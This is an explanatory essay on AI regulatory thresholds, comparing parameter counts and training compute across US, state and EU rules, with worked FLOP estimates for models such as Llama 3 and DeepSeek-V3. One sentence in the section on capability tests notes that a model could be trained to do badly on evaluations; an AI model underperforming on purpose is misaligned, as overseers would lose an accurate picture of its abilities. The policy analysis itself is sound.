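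NTIA began in February 2024 with a request for comments in the Federal Register, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA quoted the definition, including its parameter clause, but described the key trait of these models as the number of ways people can use them. It also asked how regulation could address both the models' large scale and the falling compute needed to fine-tune them. A parameter floor does little to address the second problem, because fine-tuning can give a model new abilities with little compute and without changing its parameter count.

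SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industries, urged policymakers not to expand the term beyond the order's intended scope on the basis of "theoretical capabilities". This is mainly an objection to a loose reading of the fifth condition, under which almost any capable model "could be easily modified" to do harm. A firm parameter minimum limits how many models such a reading could cover.

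In the *Background* chapter of its July 2024 report, NTIA gives models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of models outside the definition, which sets the lower bound of "tens of billions" at 10 billion. It also calls Mixtral 8x7b, an open-weight model from Mistral, a dual-use foundation model, without discussing whether Mixtral could help anyone build a weapon or break into a network. The agency seems to have used size as a shorthand for the whole definition, or to have read "could be easily modified" very broadly.

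Model size can also affect how easily authorities can use takedown requests to stop a model's weights from spreading. In the same chapter, NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A data-centre company can respond to a legal request, but someone running a small model on a laptop is much harder to find.

NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter contains the government's own criticism of the parameter clause. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released within six months after the order, has too few parameters to meet the definition. Yet it beats Meta's older Llama 2 70B, which NTIA says does meet it, on a number of benchmarks.

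The comparison is weaker evidence about danger, since ordinary benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help with weapons. Compute wouldn't have ranked the two models correctly either, though a compute threshold would at least have treated them almost alike. Meta reported about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3 and 2 trillion for Llama 2, so the formula gives 7.2·10^23 FLOP for the smaller Llama 3 model and 8.4·10^23 for the larger Llama 2 model.

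NTIA also notes that some kinds of models are inherently small. The agency says Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, seems to fit most of the definition, but some other biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. Many image and video generators need no more than 10 billion, and people can make a deepfake video on a personal computer.

Biological tools are a stronger example than deepfakes because the order names biological weapons as a danger. Removing the parameter clause still wouldn't have brought in all such tools, since a narrow tool might fail the conditions on broad data and wide applicability. Deepfakes can do serious harm, but it's doubtful that they belong with the order's examples of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

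NTIA expected any numerical measure to go out of date as algorithms and hardware improved. It accepted such measures as a first step for finding models that deserve a closer look, and recommended that the government develop definitions based on more factors. It listed ten:

- number of parameters
- training compute
- training data
- architecture and training methods
- versatility
- potential risks
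- access and adoption
- emergence, meaning abilities that nobody explicitly trained for
- evaluated capabilities
- the types of information the model can process

NTIA lists parameter count first among its factors, as Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act does, but says that the weight of each factor depends on the situation. Its main recommendation was that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them for the time being, so the choice of parameter threshold had no immediate effect.

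### Commerce's proposed rule

The reporting duty needed permanent regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made reporting quarterly. A company would have had to notify BIS if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had a similar duty. BIS left biological models for a separate survey.

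The rule copies the order's five-part definition, including "tens of billions", into the definitions at its end. The trigger is "any AI model training run" above the compute figure, whatever the model's size. The definition would have mattered only at the next stage, when BIS sent the company questions about its dual-use foundation models and the company had 30 days to answer. Even then, a company would have gained little by arguing that its model had too few parameters to meet the definition, because BIS could add questions on other topics.

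BIS gave more precise instructions for counting compute than for counting parameters. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations, the same convention behind the six FLOP per parameter per token in the training formula. Otherwise, a company could have counted the pair as one operation and reported a run of 1.5·10^26 operations as 7.5·10^25, below the threshold. The rule has no similar instruction for counting parameters and does not define "tens of billions" as a specific number.

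BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. All were well-resourced technology companies, and the compute threshold was higher than the compute used for "all or virtually all models in use". A parameter test alone would have covered many more models, since GPT-3 had passed 100 billion parameters four years earlier.

When BIS asked for comments on its thresholds, it gave only figures for compute and network speed. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued for replacing compute with tests of what models can do. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, also within the Commerce Department, had recommended assessing risk by capability in its draft guidelines of July 2024. The same argument would apply to parameter count, but critics of the rule had little reason to attack the count because it didn't trigger any reports.

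President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule, so the definition was never used to settle a dispute over a particular model. The policy archive AGORA now marks the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) as defunct.

### A Massachusetts bill written with ChatGPT

The first of the bills with a parameter floor came before the order. Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold introduced it in early 2023 to regulate "large-scale generative artificial intelligence models". *Bill S.31* was drafted with the help of ChatGPT and ends with a disclaimer that any errors are the fault of its human authors, not the language model.

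The bill covers every generative model with at least a billion parameters, whether it produces text, images or something else. It sets no condition about danger, breadth of use or number of users, so coverage depends almost entirely on the parameter count. The largest GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters that struggles to write a coherent page, would have come under the same rules as ChatGPT. An image generator with 900 million parameters would have been exempt, even if many people used it to make deepfakes.

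S.31 is unusual in defining "parameter", but it defines the term too broadly, as "any variable or value used to control the operation or output" of a model. This includes far more than the values a model learns in training. It would cover the fixed grids in GPT-2's weight files, which control the model's operation, and the settings a user chooses to make answers longer or more varied. A company's model with just under a billion learned values could therefore have exceeded the bill's threshold.

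Companies above the parameter threshold would have had to watermark generated text or offer another way to authenticate it, get people's consent before using their data, and assess risks regularly. They would also have had to register with the state's attorney general and describe the model, including its "capacity". The bill measures capacity in parameters, so this probably meant disclosing the parameter count. The public registry was to list companies, and the bill doesn't make clear whether the model descriptions would also have been public.

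S.31 never became law. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) lists it as dead from 28 December 2023, when a new draft replaced it. The Massachusetts Legislature's new draft sets no minimum parameter count in its section on AI. It would have created a board to study and regulate "automated decision systems", a term that includes any computer program or statistical model meant to aid or replace human decisions. The board could have regulated the 13-parameter rent network described earlier if a Massachusetts housing authority had used it to set rents.

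Finegold returned to large models in January 2025 with the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), this time defining them by compute and cost. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3·10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. (The legislature's web page has lost the superscripts, so the main threshold appears there as "1026" operations.) The duties are much heavier than in S.31. A developer would have to be able to shut the model down fully and would have to hire an outside investigator every year.

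### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

U.S. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia has twice introduced a bill to cover models with at least one billion parameters. The first, with Anna Eshoo, was the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R. 6881). The second, with Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs, was the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094). Both would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what companies must publish about their models and what they must submit to the agency.

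| | H.R. 6881 (December 2023) | H.R. 8094 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | "Generally contains at least 1,000,000,000" | The same |
| Dangerous capability | Required of every covered model | One of four alternative triggers |
| Monthly users | Over 30,000, or the output trigger below | Over 10 million, as an alternative trigger |
| Monthly outputs | Over 100,000 | No trigger |
| Monthly downloads | No trigger | Over 10 million, as an alternative trigger |
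| Training compute | No trigger | Over 10^26 operations, as an alternative trigger |
| Open-source models | FTC to consider special provisions | Exempt if fully open-source |

The 2023 definition follows the executive order almost word for word, apart from the lower figure and the word "generally". That word makes the minimum less strict, but it's unclear by how much. It might let the FTC include a model with 900 million parameters that otherwise resembles a larger one. It might also just describe what foundation models are usually like, in which case the figure is hardly a threshold. The user and output figures have no such qualifier, so they would give a company more certainty.

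In the 2026 version, the floor affects very few cases. A company must comply only if its model also meets one of the four triggers, and most models that meet one are far larger than a billion parameters. The floor is practically irrelevant to the compute trigger, because a dense model with a billion parameters would need about 17,000 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The floor could matter for a 500-million-parameter assistant that runs on phones and gets 12 million downloads a month. The model would meet the download trigger, but its developer could argue that it is too small to be a foundation model.

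H.R. 8094 lets the FTC update the thresholds for users, downloads and compute, but not the one-billion-parameter threshold. The same clause lets it update a number of "monthly output instances", a trigger that the sponsors removed after 2023. If small models became more capable, the agency would have to rely on the word "generally" in the bill or ask Congress for a new law.

H.R. 8094, a transparency bill, would require information including a model's training data, limitations, benchmark results and the compute used to train and run it, but not its parameter count. The 2023 list also omitted the count, though it let the FTC add other items. A company would therefore need to know its model's parameter count to determine whether the law applied, but would not have to disclose it.

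The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) presents the bill as protecting small deployers and researchers while placing more requirements on the "highest-impact" models. The bill separates these groups mainly through its user and download triggers. A university team can easily train or adapt a model with more than a billion parameters, but it is unlikely to attract 10 million users a month. Raising the user threshold from 30,000 to 10 million was probably the most important change between the two versions.

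In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Beyer said the sponsors were "trying not to be Europe," with its heavy-handed AI Act, but didn't want "the Wild West" either. The bill does use the same parameter figure as recital 98 of the EU's Act, though. It came shortly after the White House proposed a national framework that would override state laws, and AI companies had been asking for a single federal standard on transparency.

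H.R. 6881 lapsed without becoming law. The House sent H.R. 8094 to its Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced, and the bill will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### State laws and the federal order of 2026

The state laws that passed set no minimum parameter count. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. H.R. 8094 uses nearly the same three elements but adds self-supervision and a billion-parameter threshold. Under SB 53, a foundation model is a "frontier model" if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue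 above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on compute. The version the legislature passed in June covered smaller models too, if a developer made them by distilling a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on the compute. Distillation can make a small model very capable, and the provision covered such models without setting a minimum or maximum size.

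Switching from parameters to compute doesn't solve the problem NTIA raised about small, capable models. The 8-billion-parameter model that can explain how to make a nerve agent would need about 2,100 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would be even further from that threshold than from the executive order's "tens of billions" of parameters.

A federal order of 2026 comes closer to covering dangerous models that are small and cheap to train. Agencies identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of what the models can do, so such a model could qualify despite its size. But the agencies would first have to choose it for testing, and they might pass it over partly because of its low parameter count. Outsiders also can't repeat a classified test or judge whether the agencies set the right threshold, whereas a developer can calculate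 in advance whether a model will exceed 10 billion parameters or 10^26 operations.

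## Why most regulators chose training compute

The thresholds that trigger the heaviest duties, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 operations in American rules, both use training compute. The European Commission uses compute because one figure covers both a model's size and its training data. Heim and Koessler compare compute with ten other metrics and conclude that it is the best one for deciding which models a regulator should look at first.

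They discuss parameter count in a single paragraph. They accept that it tracks capability and is easy to measure. But it can change without necessarily changing capability, since some designs, such as mixtures of experts, can add many parameters and pruning can remove them. They also think a parameter threshold would add little to a compute threshold, because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same data.

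### Two models in opposite order

GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3 8B show how far the two measures can diverge. With the token counts that their developers reported, the 6 · P · D formula gives:

GPT-3: 6 · (174.6·10^9) · (300·10^9) ≈ 3.1·10^23 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 · (8·10^9) · (15·10^12) = 7.2·10^23 FLOP

Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than twice the compute to train. A law that applied to models with at least 10 billion parameters would cover GPT-3 but not Llama, and a law that applied to models trained with more than 5·10^23 FLOP would do the opposite. The second law would better reflect the models' capabilities. Hooker points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, an open-weight model slightly larger than GPT-3 and released three years later.

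Training compute also misranks some pairs of models, including Falcon and Llama. Falcon's developer reported 3.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.8·10^24 FLOP, five times Llama's figure, although Falcon is the weaker model. Parameter count misranks the pair by a wider margin, because Falcon has 22 times as many parameters.

Pruning also separates the two measures, because it lowers a model's parameter count without lowering its training compute. Suppose someone prunes Llama 3 8B to 6 billion parameters and retrains it briefly to recover performance. The parameter count falls by a quarter, but the training compute is still at least 7.2·10^23 FLOP, because pruning doesn't reduce the computation already done. An official who didn't know about the pruning and applied the formula to the new weight file would get 5.4·10^23. Some pruning methods only set weights to zero and leave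 them in the file, so a parameter threshold would also need a rule on whether zeros count.

Heim and Koessler go further and argue that compute implies the parameter count, assuming developers choose the most efficient balance of parameters and data. That assumption doesn't hold for these models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study put the best balance at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Llama's training compute would imply a model with about 77 billion parameters, nearly ten times its real size. Meta used almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, presumably because a small model is cheaper to run. So a compute threshold takes account of size, but nobody can calculate the size from the compute.

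### Compute, parameters and capability tests compared

The link between compute and risk has several steps. Training a model with more compute lowers its loss, a measure of its error in predicting data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and more people come to depend on them. Every step has exceptions. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to attack a power grid and how well its operator defends it. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

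They rate compute and the alternatives on several features and describe the ratings as a first pass. The table gives their ratings for three of the metrics.

| | Number of parameters | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to risk | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Available before training | Yes | Yes | No, but before release |
| Ease of measurement | High | High | Medium |
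| Ease of checking by outsiders | High | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of manipulation | Medium | High | Low to medium |
| Link to development cost | Medium to high | High | Medium to high |

Compute rates only half a step or one step higher than parameter count, and only on risk, manipulation and cost. Manipulation probably matters most of the three for a legal threshold. A company can get under a parameter limit with little loss of capability by building a slightly smaller model and training it for longer. To get under a compute limit, it has to train less, which makes the model worse unless its methods improve.

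Of the three, capability tests are the most closely linked to risk but the easiest to manipulate. A company can pick the tests that suit it, or train the model to do badly on them. The paper's "medium" rating for ease of measurement seems too high, because Heim and Koessler elsewhere call such testing very challenging. Slightly rewording a question can change the result, and a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

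Estimates of training compute are also available earlier than test results. A company can make one when it books the chips, months before there is a model to test, so a regulator can require it to protect the weights during training. Parameter count is available just as early.

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a low rental price for chips and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts most universities and start-ups. It exempts fewer every year, because the compute a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a 10^25 FLOP run that cost $7 million in mid-2024 would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026.

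### A filter, with tests to follow

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve only as an initial filter, whereas much of the criticism assumes that they are meant to measure danger. A company whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, though that number isn't meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

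Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a similar division of labour, in which compute selects models for scrutiny and capabilities trigger safeguards. Ideally, a limit on estimated risk would determine when a model needs more safeguards, as in American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet reliably estimate an AI model's risk in this way, so Koessler et al. recommend using risk estimates mainly to help set the capability thresholds.

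The EU AI Act mostly fits this scheme, but its threshold also triggers the duties to reduce risks and protect the model against cyberattack, regardless of the test results. Heim and Koessler think codes of practice should adjust those duties to the results.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on the ground that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until agencies can evaluate models well themselves. If a company only has to register its model, a badly placed threshold does little harm beyond unnecessary paperwork. This argument is persuasive for registration and reporting, but it wouldn't justify using compute alone to ban a model's release. The paper says such rules would need careful cost-benefit analysis.

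### Algorithmic progress

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in an essay that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main reason is that developers keep learning to build more capable models with less compute, through cleaner data, better training methods and new architectures. On one public leaderboard, the top score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

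This evidence is stronger against parameter thresholds than against compute thresholds. The leaderboard comparison holds size roughly constant but not compute, and training runs for small models grew much longer during those years, so part of the improvement must have come from the extra compute. The same is true of Hooker's other examples, such as Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM with less than 5% of its parameters.

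Still, algorithms are improving quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, in two years it would take 1.1·10^24 at the slow end of that range and 2.8·10^21, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 took, at the fast end. A regulator who wanted to lower the threshold to match would hardly know where to set it. The paper adds that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

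Heim and Koessler answer that this is progress rather than evasion. At any given time, a company can't cut its compute without making its model worse, so the threshold still captures the leading models, and a regulator can revise it as methods improve. But they acknowledge that lowering the threshold in step with algorithmic progress would bring in more and more small companies and academic groups, while leaving it in place would exempt increasingly capable models. They note that the threshold may not need to fall as fast as the compute needed for a given capability, because society may get better at defending itself.

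Effective compute is a metric meant to account for improvements in algorithms. It measures how much compute a model's performance would have required without them. If better methods make training four times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4·10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler find the idea promising but advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which test of performance to use, and publishing effective compute alongside actual training compute would reveal how good a company's methods are.

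Another reply is that discovering better algorithms also takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers must run experiments to develop and validate new methods, so restricting access to compute may slow algorithmic progress too. This strengthens the case for controlling chips but does little to support a reporting threshold, which doesn't restrict anyone's experiments.

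### Distillation

A company can also get a capable model with relatively little compute by distilling an existing one. For example, a student model with 8 billion parameters could train on 5 trillion tokens generated by a dense teacher model with 500 billion parameters that was trained with 10^26 FLOP.

Writing the text: 2 · (500·10^9) · (5·10^12) = 5·10^24 FLOP

Training the student: 6 · (8·10^9) · (5·10^12) = 2.4·10^23 FLOP

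If the teacher's text is private, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate it as well as the compute used to train the student. The total is about 5.2·10^24 FLOP, or half the threshold for systemic-risk models. The Commission's guidelines apparently leave out the 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher. Including it would put the student far above the threshold, but it would do the same to any small model trained on even a few pages of a large model's output.

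The gap is narrower when one company owns both the teacher and the student model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), smaller variants of a larger model still count as general-purpose if the larger one did. The same should apply to the systemic-risk tier, though the Commission might have to decide case by case whether a distilled student is a variant or a new model. The rule doesn't narrow the gap when a different company makes the student.

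Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* argues that a distilled model below the threshold can still be classified, because the Act also allows benchmarks and other technical tools as evidence of high-impact capabilities. This is legally correct, but in practice someone at the AI Office would have to notice the model and test it, which a threshold is supposed to make unnecessary. A parameter threshold would be no better, since the purpose of distillation is to produce a small model.

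### Reasoning at run time

Compute thresholds also don't account for improvements made after training. A user can have a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or generate a hundred answers and keep the best. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that such techniques, together with others applied after the main training run, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with up to 2·10^25 FLOP.

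*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to run-time compute. It argues that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length, but it still supports training thresholds as a first screen. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) goes further and warns that run-time reasoning could undermine the whole approach of using training thresholds, although it notes that a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual run-time compute.

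It seems natural to add run-time compute to the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two quantities:

score = a · log(training compute) + b · log(run-time compute)

If the formula weights training and inference compute equally, a model trained with a tenth as much compute as another but using ten times as much per answer gets the same score. The formula captures this trade-off, but it's awkward as law because the same model would score differently when it answers a quick question and when it works on a problem overnight. A developer can't know in advance how customers will use its model, and if the model is open-weight, the developer may never find out. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the same difficulty and suggests supplementing the 10^26 threshold with a lower one, presumably for systems that use a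 lot of inference compute.

Heim and Koessler expected these enhancements to leave the ranking of models mostly intact, since some of them work better on larger models, and they suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. They wrote before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Their advice to count only the main training run is now harder to justify. They based it partly on later training being small, usually around 1% of the compute used for the main run and at most about 14% for any general-purpose model they knew of. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists reinforcement learning, efficiency gains and distillation as threats to the threshold. The Commission's broader count addresses the first of these because it includes later training.

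Cost also limits how far run-time reasoning can replace training compute. Training is a one-off expense, but run-time reasoning costs money with every answer. If a company trained a model with a hundredth of the compute and made up for it at run time, the recurring expense would be a real obstacle to serving millions of people, but hardly an obstacle for a criminal who needs one good answer.

### Different kinds of models

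A single compute threshold applies equally to protein models and chatbots, though they need very different amounts of compute. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the American order's separate threshold for biological models by a factor of six without seeming riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

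Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, where data quality matters more and there is little research on how abilities grow with scale. Hooker argues that thresholds can also penalise multilingual language models, because each additional language takes extra compute to learn. A model that serves speakers of fifty languages can exceed a threshold that an equally capable English-only model stays under.

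### Records that are hard to audit

Neither the finished model nor its weight file shows how much compute was used to train it, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's logs, the developer's description of the model and data, or a cloud company's billing records. Heim and Koessler stress the billing records, because a cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model. But some of the largest developers, such as Google, train in their own data centres, so no independent company can confirm their usage.

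Models with several parents are harder still. One company may release a model halfway through its development, and a second may continue the training. Hooker also asks what to do when a developer trains several models separately and then averages their weights into one. The compute of the final model could be the sum for all of them or the figure for a single one, and the rules she examined didn't specify which. Nor did they say whether to add up the compute of several small models that work together in one product. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based partly on her essay, asks policymakers for clearer rules on calculating FLOP. (Cohere develops models and has a commercial interest in the answer.)

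The Commission's 2025 guidelines resolved some of this by listing what to include and allowing a 30% error, but verification remains a problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the ones about compute. The problem is greater for models close to the threshold. A company that used 10^27 FLOP could hardly claim to have used 9·10^24 and be believed, but one that used 1.2·10^25 might.

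### What a parameter count does better

Parameter count is easier to check than training compute because it is a property of the finished model. Anyone can find an open-weight model's size from the file headers within minutes, even if the developer is anonymous or refuses to cooperate. The files don't show how much data the model was trained on, so outsiders can only guess at the training compute.

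The parameter count also helps people estimate what hardware they need to run a model. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would take up about 350 gigabytes and need five data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Llama took more compute to train, however, so ranking the two models' hardware needs by training compute would wrongly put Llama first.

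These advantages make parameter count useful to a regulator who has already decided to look at a model, or who has only a weight file, but they don't make it a better trigger for oversight.

### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Hooker complains that no government has justified its choice of threshold. The effect of the EU's threshold was at least clear in 2024. Heim and Koessler placed that year's most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold covered them and the American one was set to cover their successors. Leading models now use roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The EU's threshold is about a hundredth of that.

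The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP now covers many more models than it used to. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing it, Inflection-2, and estimated that a handful of others had also crossed it. Counts for 2026 conflict. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) relays a figure of more than 30 models from the research organisation Epoch AI, but another article by Tech Jack Solutions gives Epoch's April figure as 12 "notable" models, which may come from a narrower list. Neither article is a strong source, and developers have released many large models since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before.

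Whether that is too many depends on what the threshold is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model trained with a hundredth of their compute is unlikely to match them. By that definition, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute. But the aim may instead be to catch models that could do serious harm. Even at the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of three a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would match one trained with about 2.7·10^26 FLOP three years earlier. It would be more capable than any model that existed when the legislators agreed on the figure. If they were worried about the models of that time, they should worry about this one too, unless experience has shown that the worry was exaggerated or defences have improved.

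The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding. Better hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more companies will cross the threshold, but it doesn't make a model trained with that much compute more or less dangerous.

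France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis. By April it still hadn't committed to an update, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), though he expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months.

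Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the Digital Omnibus neither suspended nor postponed the duties for general-purpose models. Uuk's summary of the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, doesn't mention the threshold. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a new figure.

A threshold that adjusts automatically would avoid these delays. Hooker proposes tying it to a percentile of the models released each year and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the largest model's compute, which would now be about 10^26 FLOP. But a company planning a training run couldn't be sure whether the rules would apply, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold before its own run finished. Automatic increases would also release older models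 from oversight without anyone checking that they were harmless, so Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override the formula.

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend the idea of a threshold rather than the specific number. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. This argument supports a threshold near the frontier more strongly than one a hundred times lower.

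On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed US federal cutoff at the same figure, 10^25 FLOP, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for legislation on AI safety. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that small developers would come under rules meant for the most advanced systems and that their larger rivals could absorb the cost more easily. He is probably right that small firms would be affected, if a run of that size now costs only a few million dollars. How much it would hurt them depends on the duties, since a yearly outside audit costs much more than filling in a form.

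## How sparse models complicate a parameter test

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, contains 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A law that covered models with at least 50 billion parameters would apply to it only if the threshold referred to total parameters. Compute thresholds don't fully avoid the problem, because the 6 · P · D formula also needs a parameter count.

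### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Every transformer layer has an attention part and a simpler network that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network, in most of its layers, with many parallel networks called experts. A small extra component called the router chooses a few experts for each token.

In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers have 257 experts each. One of them processes every token, and the other 256 compete. DeepSeek (2024) sets out the steps in the model's technical report:

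1. The token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router stores a list of the same length for each competing expert. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.
2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the permanent expert process the token. The other 248 do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's share of the eight scores and adds up the results. It then adds the permanent expert's output and the token's original list.

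If a router picked only two experts, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their outputs would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The next token in the same sentence may go to entirely different experts. Developers train the router together with the experts and must keep it from sending most tokens to the same few experts. DeepSeek does this by slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones when the router selects experts.

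Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 has about 44 million parameters, in three blocks of 7,168 by 2,048. Multiplying this by the number of experts gives most of both parameter counts:

All experts: 58 · 257 · 44 million ≈ 656 billion

Experts that one token uses: 58 · 9 · 44 million ≈ 23 billion

The remaining 14 billion or so, mostly in the attention parts, serve every token.

Processing a token uses only the 37 billion active parameters, but whoever runs the model must store all 671 billion, because an expert that is idle for one token may be needed for the next. If the router chose experts evenly and independently for each token, 22 tokens would be enough to use half of a layer's competing experts, and 100 tokens would use 96% of them. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how best to configure sparse models, notes that adding experts barely raises the compute but takes up more memory.

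### DeepSeek-V3 and the EU's compute threshold

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives very different results for the two parameter counts:

Active parameters: 6 · (37·10^9) · (14.8·10^12) ≈ 3.3·10^24 FLOP

Total parameters: 6 · (671·10^9) · (14.8·10^12) ≈ 6.0·10^25 FLOP

A sparse model's training compute can be estimated from all its parameters or from only those active for each token. The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models, 10^25 FLOP, can fall between the two estimates. The lower estimate is the right one, because an expert that doesn't process a token needs no arithmetic for it in the forward or backward pass.

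The compute estimates can be checked against DeepSeek's reported chip time of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. At the H100's rated 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chips could have performed at most 9.9·10^24 FLOP in that time. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit number format, which doubles the chip's speed and raises the maximum to about 2.0·10^25. The figure based on total parameters is three times that maximum, so the chips could not have done that much arithmetic.

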